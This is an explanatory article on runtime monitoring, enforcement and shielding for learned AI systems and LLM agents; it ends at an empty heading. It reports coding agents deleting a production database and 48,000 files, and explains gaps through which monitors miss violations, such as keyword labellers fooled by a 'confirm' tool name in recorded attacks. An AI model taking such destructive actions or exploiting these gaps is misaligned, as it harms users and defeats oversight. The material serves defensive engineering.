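# Runtime monitoring of safety properties in learned AI systems

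## What does runtime monitoring check, and what does it assume?

Runtime monitoring checks a system against a formal rule while the system runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads the system's actions one at a time and reports after each whether the rule still holds. The methods come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that grew out of the automatic checking of system models. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart had cars and power plants in mind, but engineers now also attach monitors to neural networks, to reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward) and to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools.

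A runtime monitor might check that an agent that manages files never deletes anything without earlier approval. An incident in April 2026 shows the need for such a rule. A coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had production-level access to the company's cloud provider and deleted the data with a single call to it, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

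### Traces, alphabets and labels

A trace is the sequence of events that a system produces while it runs. The alphabet, written Σ, is the set of all events that can appear in a trace. The file rule needs only three events: *approve* (a person approves a deletion), *delete* (the agent deletes something) and *other* (anything else). A short trace might be *other, other, approve, delete*.

Events are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one step. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) fix a finite set AP of these propositions and define the alphabet as the set of all subsets of AP, so each event records exactly which facts hold at that step. The two facts "someone approved a deletion" and "the agent deleted something" give four possible events. The file rule has only three because it allows at most one of these facts to hold at each step, and its event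 *other* means that neither holds.

Many kinds of things can count as a fact. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* mentions tests on a program's variables, function calls, and whether a particular thread holds a particular lock. In ordinary software, a programmer can read these directly by adding a few lines of code. But a learned system produces camera images, free text or tool calls, and a separate component, the labeller, has to turn these into atomic propositions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and translates each message into propositions.

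Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues did the same with tool calls in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor, without running any agent. One run, from a collection of 483 recorded attacks on tool-using agents called STAC, consists of four calls: *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and *delete*. Their labeller matches keywords in the tool names. It discards the two read-only calls, labels the third call an approval and labels the fourth a destructive action. In the three-event alphabet this is the trace above, *other, other, approve, delete*. The monitor receives only these labels, and it reports no violation because the approval comes before the deletion.

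### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

The file rule is a safety property, which is usually described as a rule that a "bad thing" never happens. Roşu traces this description to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually carries out every deletion that a person approves".

To make the difference exact, one needs a language for rules about order. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and P ("once in the past"), and the file rule becomes

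G(*delete* → P *approve*)

which reads: at every step, if a deletion happens, an approval happened at some point before. Roşu uses a formula of the same shape for a system in which users must authenticate before they reach a resource.

A bad prefix of a rule is a finite word *u* over the alphabet such that no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies the rule. Leucker and Schallhart credit the notion to Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. A rule is a safety property when every infinite trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. The word *other, delete* is a bad prefix of the file rule, since an approval that arrives afterwards repairs nothing. The word *other, other* is harmless so far, but the next event could be a deletion, so the only honest verdict is "not yet decided". After *other, approve* the verdict is "satisfied", for good: the formula asks only for some earlier approval, and from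 here on every deletion has one. (That is more generous than most people would want.)

The liveness rule about approved deletions, G(*approve* → F *delete*), has no bad prefix. If a person approves a deletion and a million steps pass without one, the deletion could still come at the next step, so no finite trace proves a violation. No finite trace proves that the rule holds either, because a later approval may never be followed by a deletion. Leucker and Schallhart make this argument about requests and acknowledgements, and conclude that a monitor for such a rule always returns "not yet decided". Adding a deadline turns many such rules into safety properties that a monitor can check. For example, a rule that requires a deletion within ten steps of every approval is violated once the tenth step passes without one.

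Roşu proves that every safety property can be written as "always P", where P concerns only the past. To check the file rule at any moment, a monitor only has to remember whether an approval has occurred, and a small automaton can do this.

### Checking in advance, watching, and intervening

Model checking, the older technique, determines before a system runs whether every trace that a model of the system can produce satisfies a given rule. A positive answer is a very strong guarantee to the extent that the model resembles the real system. The technique is hard to apply because somebody has to build the model, and the number of its states tends to grow very rapidly.

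Monitoring checks only whether the current trace satisfies the rule. Leucker and Schallhart note that when rules and systems are given as nondeterministic finite automata, checking all traces is PSPACE-complete, while checking a single trace is NLOGSPACE-complete and therefore much easier. Monitoring also works on a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But it gives no information about runs that have not happened, and by itself it does not prevent violations, so when the monitor reports one on *other, delete*, the file is already gone.

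Enforcement also changes the execution, so the monitor must be able to hold an operation before it takes effect. Many observation points don't allow this. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) therefore distinguishes events that only report activity from events that hold an operation until the monitors return their verdicts. He proves that blocking keeps a system within a safety rule if four conditions hold. Every effect must pass through a checkpoint that can hold operations. The checkpoint must handle operations one at a time, checking each against the actual execution history. It must reject every operation that would break the rule. Finally, a rejection or a monitor failure must stop the operation.

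The monitor's behavior also depends on whether *delete* means an attempted or a completed deletion. If it means an attempt, one blocked request leaves the monitor permanently in the state "violated", and a policy of blocking on every violation will then refuse later deletions, even those a person approved. If it means a completed deletion, the blocked request never enters the trace.

In some systems, intervening at the forbidden act is too late. A car that starts braking one metre from a wall has not yet broken the rule "do not touch the wall", but it can no longer stop in time. A shield intervenes earlier by replacing or ruling out actions that could make harm unavoidable. It needs a world model, a formal description of how the environment can respond, to find those actions, and it treats the environment as an opponent in a game.

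People use monitoring and enforcement for learned systems mainly because checking these systems in advance works poorly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem" despite years of effort. In one of their example tasks, a tool is given a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a bound on how far the image may change, and a time limit. It must prove that no permitted change alters the classification, or find one that does. The result covers only one network near one input. The file rule concerns a long sequence of tool calls, each of which depends on what the outside world returned to the previous one, and *SoK* calls static verification of whole pipelines that contain a large language model currently impractical. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement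 Learning* (2025), a review of shielding, starts from the fact that reinforcement learning by itself gives no safety guarantee during or after training. Ferrando observes that agents add a further difficulty because the model selects its actions and their arguments only at runtime.

So the case for monitoring rests largely on the limits of other methods, and *SoK* presents it as a complement to verification in advance. How much assurance monitoring provides depends on its assumptions.

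### Six assumptions

Textbooks state some of the assumptions explicitly. Bollig includes a finite set of propositions in his definitions and lists complete observation among the conditions of classical runtime verification. Another of his conditions is that monitoring requires no assumptions about the system, so any event may follow any other. Other assumptions usually go unstated because, in a conventional program, there is no doubt about which events are function calls. The last two assumptions in the following list concern intervention.

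1. *The possible events form a finite, known set.* An agent with access to a command line can put together actions that no rule-writer thought of. Kekatos and colleagues defined five broad classes of risky action, such as destroying data, moving money and sending information out, and in 136 of the 483 STAC attacks the harmful last step belonged to none of them. Some of those steps edited spam rules or changed calendars. Under the file rule, an agent that overwrites a document with blanks produces the event *other*.

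2. *The monitor sees every event, in order.* People approve things in conversation, and a monitor may be reading only tool calls. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the STAC attacks for approvals by tool name, they found 6 chains with one; when they searched the users' messages for language that grants permission, they found 39. A monitor that never receives *approve* turns the file rule into a ban on all deletion. Deletions can go missing as well, since an agent may hand a task to another agent whose actions take place, as Ferrando points out, outside the local runtime.

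3. *Every label is true.* The labeller of Kekatos and colleagues at first took the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, and so mistook unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack for approvals. On 54 tool names that the researchers had classified by hand, about one in ten of its labels was wrong, and it missed about one in six of the labels it should have assigned. The four-call trace from STAC raises a harder doubt. STAC contains only attacks, and the last call of each chain is the harmful one. The monitor let this deletion pass because the agent had called a tool with "confirm" in its name. A model's statement that an action has approval, Ferrando warns, is no evidence of approval.

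4. *The rule says what its author meant.* Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a programmer who wants a program to close every file it opens and writes G(*open* → F *close*). A program that opens two files and closes only the second satisfies the formula. The file rule has the same defect, since permission to delete one temporary file covers every later deletion, the production database included. In a program with a fixed routine the gap might never matter. An agent that chooses its targets as it goes can end up in it without any intent to cheat.

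5. *A shield's world model covers what can happen.* Shields start from domain knowledge in the form of a model of the environment, possibly a partial one, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, explain. Suppose the model for a file agent treats a disk as a tree of separate folders, so that deleting one folder leaves the rest intact. Windows also has junctions, folder entries that redirect to some other folder. In September 2026 a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled them, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A shield with the tree model could have passed such a deletion as harmless.

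6. *A safe alternative is available in time.* For a file agent the alternative is usually cheap, because refusing a deletion leaves everything as it was, but the refusal has to come before the call goes out. The September deletion took just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported, and a person who happened to be watching might have saved some of the files. At PocketOS, where one call did the damage, an alarm after the call would have been useless. A drone in flight cannot simply refuse to act. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone control, counts an action as safe only if the states it can lead to avoid all obstacles and lie within a set from which the drone can recover. The method relies on the drone being in a safe state already. If a gust outside the model carries the drone out of that set, the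 shield may have no safe action left to choose.

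## How is a monitor built from a safety rule?

A programmer could write the monitor for the file rule by hand, with a single flag that switches on at the first approval. Longer rules are easy to get wrong that way, so runtime verification tools generate the monitor from the formula. The standard construction for LTL comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. They start by defining the output. After a finite trace *u*, the verdict on a rule φ is

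- *satisfied* if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *violated* if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *undecided* in all other cases.

Leucker and Schallhart connect this definition with two properties of a good monitor, impartiality and anticipation. An impartial monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation of the trace could still overturn it. An anticipatory monitor gives a final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. A monitor with only two outputs cannot be impartial, because either output would be premature after a harmless trace such as *other, other*. With three outputs, a verdict of satisfied or violated never changes, so the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches one.

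### From formula to machine

The definition refers to infinitely many continuations, and a running monitor cannot try them all. The construction therefore does that work in advance, with automata. It uses a version of LTL that looks only forward, with the operators X ("at the next step") and U ("until"), so the file rule G(*delete* → P *approve*) needs rewriting:

¬(¬*approve* U *delete*)

In words: it never happens that the trace runs without an approval until a deletion comes. From there the construction takes six steps.

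1. *Negate the rule.* Both φ and ¬φ go through the next four steps. For the file rule, ¬φ is simply ¬*approve* U *delete*.

2. *Build a Büchi automaton for each formula.* A Büchi automaton reads infinite words, and it accepts a word if some run on it passes through accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for the file rule needs two states. In A0, where no approval has come yet, it loops on *other* and moves to A1 on *approve*. It has no transition for *delete*, so a run that meets a deletion in A0 breaks off. In A1 it loops on every event. Both states are accepting. The automaton for ¬φ loops on *other* in its state N0, moves to N1 on *delete*, has no transition for *approve*, and loops on every event in N1. Only N1 is accepting, because a trace without deletions does not break the rule.

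3. *Find the live states.* A state is live if the automaton, started there, accepts at least one infinite word. A search for cycles in the graph settles this in linear time. Here all four states are live.

4. *Switch to finite words.* The states and transitions stay, but the live states become the accepting ones, and the result is an ordinary automaton for finite words. The automaton for φ now accepts exactly those finite traces that some continuation can still bring to satisfy the rule. The automaton for ¬φ accepts those that some continuation can still bring to break it.

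5. *Determinise.* An automaton may have several transitions for the same event. The power-set construction removes this ambiguity by making each new state a set of old ones. The two automata for the file rule need only a dead state each, to receive the missing transitions.

6. *Combine.* The monitor runs both automata side by side. If the automaton for φ rejects the trace so far, the verdict is violated. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, the verdict is satisfied. If both accept, the verdict is undecided. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states.

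The combined machine for the file rule starts in the pair (A0, N0). An approval sends it to (A1, dead) and a deletion to (dead, N1), and it never leaves either of those. It therefore has three states:

| State | Verdict | After *other* | After *approve* | After *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | Start | Approved | Broken |
| Approved | satisfied | Approved | Approved | Approved |
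| Broken | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

On the STAC trace *other, other, approve, delete*, the monitor outputs undecided, undecided, satisfied, satisfied. It could have stopped after the third event, just before the harmful deletion.

Bauer and colleagues work through the rule that no thread in a C++ program may start before initialisation has finished, ¬*spawn* U *init*, and arrive at the same three states. For files, their formula becomes ¬*delete* U *approve*, which is slightly stricter than the file rule because it also requires an approval to come eventually. An endless trace of *other* satisfies the file rule but violates the stricter formula. The two formulas still have the same monitor because no finite trace can reveal this difference.

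Step 3 changed nothing for the file rule, but anticipation depends on it. The formula G(*p* ∨ F *false*) requires at every step that *p* hold or that something impossible happen later, which makes it equivalent to G *p*. Some older methods work from the formula's text. Once *p* fails, the remaining obligation is F *false*, which no event can fulfil or refute, and these methods never report the violation. Step 3 finds that no infinite word is accepted from that point, so the monitor reports the violation at once. This formula is artificial, but a rule that combines several people's requirements can contain the same kind of contradiction where it is harder to see.

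### How large the machine gets

The construction can increase the monitor's size exponentially twice. Each state of the Büchi automaton records the set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must still make true. A formula with *n* subformulas has up to 2ⁿ such sets, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Determinising it adds a second exponential because each new state is a set of old states, so the finished monitor can have on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. With five subformulas, that is 2³², or about four billion. Kupferman and Vardi proved that some rules need a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size, so a better algorithm cannot remove the problem in general.

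An implementation can avoid the second exponential by skipping step 5. It stores the two nondeterministic automata and, for each one, tracks the set of states that automaton could be in after the events so far. It never lists all the possible sets, but it does more work per event.

In practice the worst case seems rare. Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on 97 LTL formulas that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had collected from real specifications. For 54 of them, the monitor could reach a final verdict, and its number of states was in the same range as the formula's length. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The researchers reasonably attribute the small sizes to the formulas rather than their method. People tend to write short rules, so the result is weak evidence about long rules generated by a program.

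### Permissions that run out

The machine never leaves the Approved state, so one approval permits every later deletion. A better rule would allow only one deletion per approval.

Its machine again has three states. In Closed, the starting state, an approval leads to Open and a deletion leads to Broken. In Open, a deletion is allowed and leads back to Closed, while further approvals change nothing. The event *other* never changes the state, and Broken is permanent. Closed and Open both have the verdict undecided, because two deletions in a row break the rule from either state. No state has the verdict satisfied, so the monitor has to keep running as long as the agent does, whereas the monitor for the original rule could stop at the first approval.

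Roşu describes a similar rule for a one-time access key: activate it, use it at most once, then close it. Only five finite traces conform to that rule, and the longest is *activate, use, close*.

The Closed/Open machine permits only one deletion even after two approvals in a row. If approvals should add up, the monitor needs a counter, and no finite machine is enough, because after *k* approvals, *k* deletions are allowed and one more is a violation, so every value of *k* needs its own state. LTL formulas always yield finite machines, so no LTL formula expresses this counting rule. The rule is still a safety property, and a program with an integer variable can monitor it easily. If unused approvals are capped at three, a finite machine with five states is enough.

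None of these versions checks whether the file the agent deletes is the one a person approved. That check requires rules that name particular objects, and a fixed alphabet of three events cannot express such rules.

### A cheaper method for rules about the past

For rules that look only backwards, such as the file rule in its original form, Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, give a much cheaper method, which they developed at NASA's Ames Research Center for checking running programs. It rests on the fact that the truth of a past-time formula now depends only on the current event and on what was true one step earlier. For "once in the past",

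P *F* holds now if *F* holds now, or if P *F* held one step earlier.

They also define an interval operator, [*F*, *H*), which is true if *F* has held at some point and *H* has been false from the latest such point up to now. Its equation is

[*F*, *H*) holds now if *H* is false now, and either *F* holds now or [*F*, *H*) held one step earlier.

This operator expresses the single-use rule directly as G(*delete* → Y [*approve*, *delete*)), where Y means "at the previous step". The formula means that whenever a deletion happens, there was an unused approval just before it.

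The method turns a formula into a short program with one bit for each subformula. When an event arrives, the program computes the bits from the smallest subformulas up to the whole formula, using the event and the bits from the previous step. If the bit for the whole formula is 0, it reports a violation. The new bits then overwrite the old ones. Here is the single-use rule on a trace with one approval and two deletions:

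| Event | Unused approval before this event | Unused approval after it | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *other* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *approve* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *delete* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *delete* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program needs two copies of the bits, one for the current step and one for the previous step. A worked example by Havelund and Roşu has nine subformulas, so it needs 18 bits, however long the trace becomes. The running time is proportional to the trace length times the formula size.

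With *n* bits, the program can still be in up to 2ⁿ configurations, so it is equivalent to a deterministic machine of exponential size, but nobody has to write that machine out. There is no second exponential blow-up because the past is already fixed. A forward-looking automaton has to allow for several ways the trace might continue, and determinising it means tracking all of them at once.

Unlike the three-valued monitor, this method reports only whether a rule holds at the current step. It does not report when a violation has become impossible, so it would keep checking the original file rule after the first approval. It can also report violations late. Suppose a rule says that, at every step, the previous event must not have been a deletion. If the fifth event is a deletion, every continuation breaks the rule. The three-valued monitor reports this immediately, but the recursive program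 reports it at the sixth event. Most past-time rules for agents, including the file rule, concern the current act, so the program reports their violations without delay.

Havelund and Roşu point out that monitoring may begin at any point in a process's life, and they treat the first observed state as if it had always held. If an engineer attaches the monitor after a deletion is approved but before it happens, the legitimate deletion counts as a violation.

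### Rules that never get a verdict

The six-step construction works for every LTL formula, but some of the resulting monitors are useless. For example, G F *p*, where *p* means "the agent makes a backup", requires infinitely many backups. As with the liveness rule about approved deletions, no finite trace settles whether the formula holds, since backups may follow at every later step or never again. The verdict is therefore always undecided, and merging equivalent states reduces the monitor to a single state.

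Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no finite extension of it leads to a final verdict. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a final verdict. For G F *p*, every finite trace is an ugly prefix. The same was true of 43 of the 97 real formulas in the test, and the monitor for each had a single, undecided state.

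Every safety property is monitorable. If some continuation of the current trace breaks the rule, following it leads to a bad prefix; otherwise, the verdict is already "satisfied". The same argument, with violation and satisfaction swapped, works for co-safety properties, which are rules whose satisfaction can always be detected after finitely many steps, such as F *approve*.

Some rules can be monitored even though they are neither safety nor co-safety properties. Bauer and colleagues give one such rule, which refutes the belief, held by many people in the field, that monitoring suits only safety rules. Bollig gives a shorter example, F *p* ∨ G *r*. If *p* means "a person reviews the run" and *r* means "the agent only reads", the rule requires that the agent only ever reads or that somebody eventually reviews the run. It is not a safety property because an agent that writes and is never reviewed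 breaks it, but no finite trace proves this, since a review could still come. It is not a co-safety property because an agent that only reads and is never reviewed satisfies it, but no finite trace proves this either. The rule is still monitorable because a review at any point would show that it is satisfied.

This example also shows that monitorability is a weak guarantee. The monitor for the review rule can output "satisfied" but never "violated", so if an agent overwrites files for a year without a review, the verdict stays "undecided" throughout. F *approve* has the same weakness. Monitorability means that some final verdict is always possible, not that the monitor will reach one or that it can report the failures one cares about. Only a safety property allows a monitor to raise an alarm for every violation.

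Checking whether a rule is monitorable can take a lot of computation. Bollig reports that the problem is PSPACE-hard for LTL and that exponential memory suffices for formulas about the future. Some combined rules don't need the full check, because if two rules are monitorable, so are their negations and their conjunction, and therefore also their disjunction. The review rule is therefore monitorable, since F *p* and G *r* both are. Once the three-valued machine has been built, a simple search can check the rule, which is monitorable if every reachable undecided state has a path to a final verdict.

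### Partial monitoring

Some rules have ugly prefixes only on some traces. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) argue in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that such rules are still worth monitoring, with a fourth verdict, "give up". They start with the finished three-valued machine and search from each undecided state for a path to a satisfied or violated state. If there is none, they relabel the state "give up". For a machine with *N* states and *E* transitions, this takes time of order *N*² + *NE*, which is modest unless the machine is very large.

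Their example is a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. The rule allows readings of low radiation until a reading of high or medium radiation comes. After a high reading the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading it must inspect tanks again and again, without end. The partial monitor behaves differently depending on the first event that is not a low reading:

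- After a high reading the verdict stays undecided until the rover moves to decontamination, and then becomes satisfied.
- After a medium reading the monitor gives up, because endless inspection is another "infinitely often" rule.
- After any other event the verdict is violated.

The partial monitor gives verdicts on two of the rule's three branches, whereas the usual practice would have been to discard the whole rule as non-monitorable. On the third branch, it signals to the operator that further checking is pointless and frees memory and computing time, which are often scarce on a robot.

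*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proves that every rule has a safety completion, the strictest safety rule that all traces satisfying the original also satisfy. A monitor for the completion reports violations on exactly the same finite traces as a monitor for the original rule, so the completion determines what the partial check can catch. For the rover, the completion requires only that the first reading other than low be high or medium. The partial monitor therefore never reports a rover that detects high radiation and stays where it is, which is arguably the failure that matters most.

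Their result also explains the six-step construction. Steps 3 and 4 turn the automaton for φ into an automaton for its safety completion. An engineer who wants only alarms can therefore leave out the automaton for ¬φ. The monitor then can't report the verdict "satisfied", which is one signal that it may stop.

Ciccone and colleagues refine the verdicts into six. Besides satisfied, violated, undecided and "give up", their monitor can report that violation has become impossible while satisfaction is still possible, or the reverse. After a high reading, the rover's monitor outputs "no violation possible any more", and an operator who cares only about violations can switch it off. The monitor for the single-use file rule outputs "no satisfaction possible" from the first step. The researchers tested a prototype on more than 100,000 randomly generated formulas and traces. Generating a monitor took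 time exponential in the size of the formula, but checking an event took about a microsecond.

In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues change the meaning of the rules instead. In robust LTL, a rule such as "the drone is always stable" comes with three weaker versions, which require the drone to be stable from some point on, infinitely often, or at least once. The monitor reports on all four. If the drone wobbles at take-off and then steadies, "always" is violated and "at least once" is satisfied, while the two versions in between stay undecided for the whole flight. With this change, all the formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested become monitorable, with no increase in worst-case complexity. However, the final verdict may concern a much weaker rule than the one its author wrote. For example, when the rule requires infinitely many backups, the monitor can confirm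 that one backup took place.

Rewriting the rule is often the better remedy, as Ferrando and Cardoso concede for simple cases. With the ten-step deadline, the monitor for the liveness rule about approved deletions has twelve states: one for "nothing pending", ten for the age of the oldest open approval, and one for "violated".

Rules with deadlines in seconds are harder to turn into monitors. Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to one logic with clocks, but in richer timed logics no algorithm can decide whether a given formula is satisfiable. Step 3 needs that decision, because a state is live only if some continuation satisfies what remains of the rule. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) therefore translates formulas into monitors piece by piece, following their syntax. For "if the first action is *a*, the second must be *b*", the monitor reads one action,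 outputs satisfied if it is not *a*, and otherwise checks whether the next action is *b*. Monitors built this way never give a wrong verdict but may miss some, and the paper identifies classes of formulas for which they miss none.

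## How does a shield block an action before harm becomes unavoidable?

The simplest way to enforce a safety rule is to stop the system just before it breaks the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a machine that does this, called a security automaton. It runs alongside a program and reads each step the program is about to take. The step goes ahead if the automaton has a transition for it from its current state. Otherwise, the enforcement mechanism terminates the program. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the "file read" state has no transition for *send*.

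Removing the state Broken turns the file rule's monitor into a security automaton. If an agent tries to delete a file without approval, the automaton halts the agent before the file is deleted.

Schneider proves that halting a program can enforce only safety properties, but halting cannot enforce all of them. For example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, as are other rules with a deadline. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting can enforce it, because a halted program takes no steps.

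*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed that whether a rule can be enforced depends on which events the enforcer can prevent. It separates controllable events from those the enforcer can only observe, such as a clock tick. Halting the system can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a controllable event. An enforcer can therefore enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by refusing the login, but it cannot enforce "a delivery within three time units of every request", because that violation happens at a tick.

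The car that brakes one metre from the wall has the same problem. It keeps moving after its control program has stopped, so the enforcer can observe the collision but not prevent it.

*Edit automata*, the subject of *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, can insert actions and suppress dangerous ones as well as halt execution. Other enforcers hold actions back until the execution has proved safe. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues argued in *Shield Synthesis* in 2015 that neither method suits a controller that must produce an output at every time step. A shield for such a controller has to replace a bad output immediately, without information about what comes next, and while a good output still exists.

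### The safety game

Treating the world model as a game between the agent and its environment shows how early a shield must block an action. In the running example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies over a grid with buildings. The drone chooses to fly north or east, but a south-west wind may push it north-east instead. A drone that flies north from cell 3A therefore ends up in 3B or 4B. The calculation assumes the worst outcome, regardless of its probability.

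Suppose that a building fills the cells 5A to 5D and that everything north of row D is free. The algorithm keeps a set of dangerous cells and works backwards from the building:

1. Start with the unsafe cells.
2. Add every cell in which each available action has a possible outcome inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no cell qualifies.

| Round | Cells added | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C, 5D | The building is there |
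| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | Either move can end in the building |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Either move can end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Either move can end in 3A or 3B |
| 4 | none | The set has reached its fixpoint |

Cell 4D borders the building but never enters the set, because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, and both are free.

The cells outside the set form the *winning region*. The drone can avoid the building forever from any of these cells, whatever the wind does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Every cell in the region has at least one such action, because otherwise step 2 would have added the cell to the set. The whole computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

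In 1A, the shield permits flying north, which leads to 1B or 2B. It blocks flying east, which could lead to 2A, even though the building is still four columns away. From 2A, three gusts in a row could carry a northbound drone through 3B and 4C into 5D, and flying east would be worse. The shield has to act in 1A, while a crash can still be ruled out, because avoiding one from 2A would depend on the wind.

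When a rule concerns the order of events, each state of the game combines a state of the world with a state of the rule's monitor, and the unsafe states are those in which the monitor reports a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds one or two litres per second, between zero and one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The rule doesn't state this limit, so a programmer writing the shield by hand would have had to work it out.

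Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only when some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could cause a violation after that action, no matter how the agent behaved later.

Engineers need to compute a shield from all the rules together, because separate shields can conflict. If one shield permits only flying north and another only flying east, the drone has no permitted action left. Halting mechanisms are easier to combine, and Schneider notes that several of them running in tandem enforce all their rules.

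### Correcting a controller as little as possible

Bloem and colleagues designed the first shields for hardware that is too complex to verify. Their shield receives the hardware's output and corrects it. In one example, the hardware controls the traffic lights at a crossing. The two roads must never both have green, and both lights must be red before green passes from one road to the other.

If the controller turns both lights green, the shield has three legal replacements, and some are better than others. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) compares two shields on the same faulty output. In the table, *gr* means green for the first road and red for the second.

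| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Both shields obey the rules, but Shield B overrides the controller only once. Shield A gives green to the second road at step 2, so it cannot output the controller's *gr* at step 3 and has to override the controller again.

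After the controller commits a violation, a *k-stabilising* shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. The design assumes that violations are rare. The synthesis tool of Bloem and colleagues starts with *k* = 1 and raises *k* until it finds a shield.

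When the controller breaks a rule, nobody can tell which legal output it should have produced. The shield therefore tracks every state to which a legal output would have led, and rules states out as later outputs arrive. It counts a second violation only if the new output is illegal in all the remaining states. Because of this tracking, the time needed to construct a shield can grow with 2²ⁿ, where *n* is the number of states in the combined automaton for the rules. In tests in 2015, Bloem and colleagues built shields for nine sets of rules for a chip that controls access to a data bus. Six took between a tenth of a second and about four minutes to construct, and the other three did not finish within an hour.

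For many systems, no bound *k* on the recovery exists, because an uncooperative controller can prolong the recovery indefinitely. Könighofer and colleagues therefore propose *admissible* shields. An admissible shield achieves the smallest bound where one exists. Where none exists, it chooses a correction that ends the recovery as soon as possible if the controller cooperates. The rules hold in either case, and only the length of the interference is uncertain.

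### Shielding an agent that learns

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, where the agent being corrected changes during training and tries random actions. A shield can intervene at two points. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Könighofer and colleagues had used the same arrangement for human operators who plan drone missions.

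Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, but it can confuse the learner. Suppose the agent proposes flying east, the shield substitutes north, and a reward arrives. The agent should credit the reward to north, the action the drone carried out. The designer must also decide how to score the rejected proposal, and Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing it or giving it the same reward. If it gets the same reward, the agent never learns to avoid unsafe proposals, and even punishment doesn't guarantee that it will, though it may. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

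The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In an experiment on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, agents ranked either one or three actions, with or without punishment. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path.

An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without a shield also converges with one, under certain conditions, because the shield and the environment together act as a single environment for the agent. The shield must respond to the same situation in the same way throughout training, or at least with the same probabilities. The agent must also have access to the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. The algorithm converges to the best behaviour that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best behaviour overall.

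*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adapting a shield during training, for example by relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilled. This may well help in practice, but the convergence argument does not cover a shield that keeps changing.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a version of Pac-Man. These problems are small by present standards, and computing each shield took less than about seven seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, whereas the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much faster.

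### Accepting a small risk

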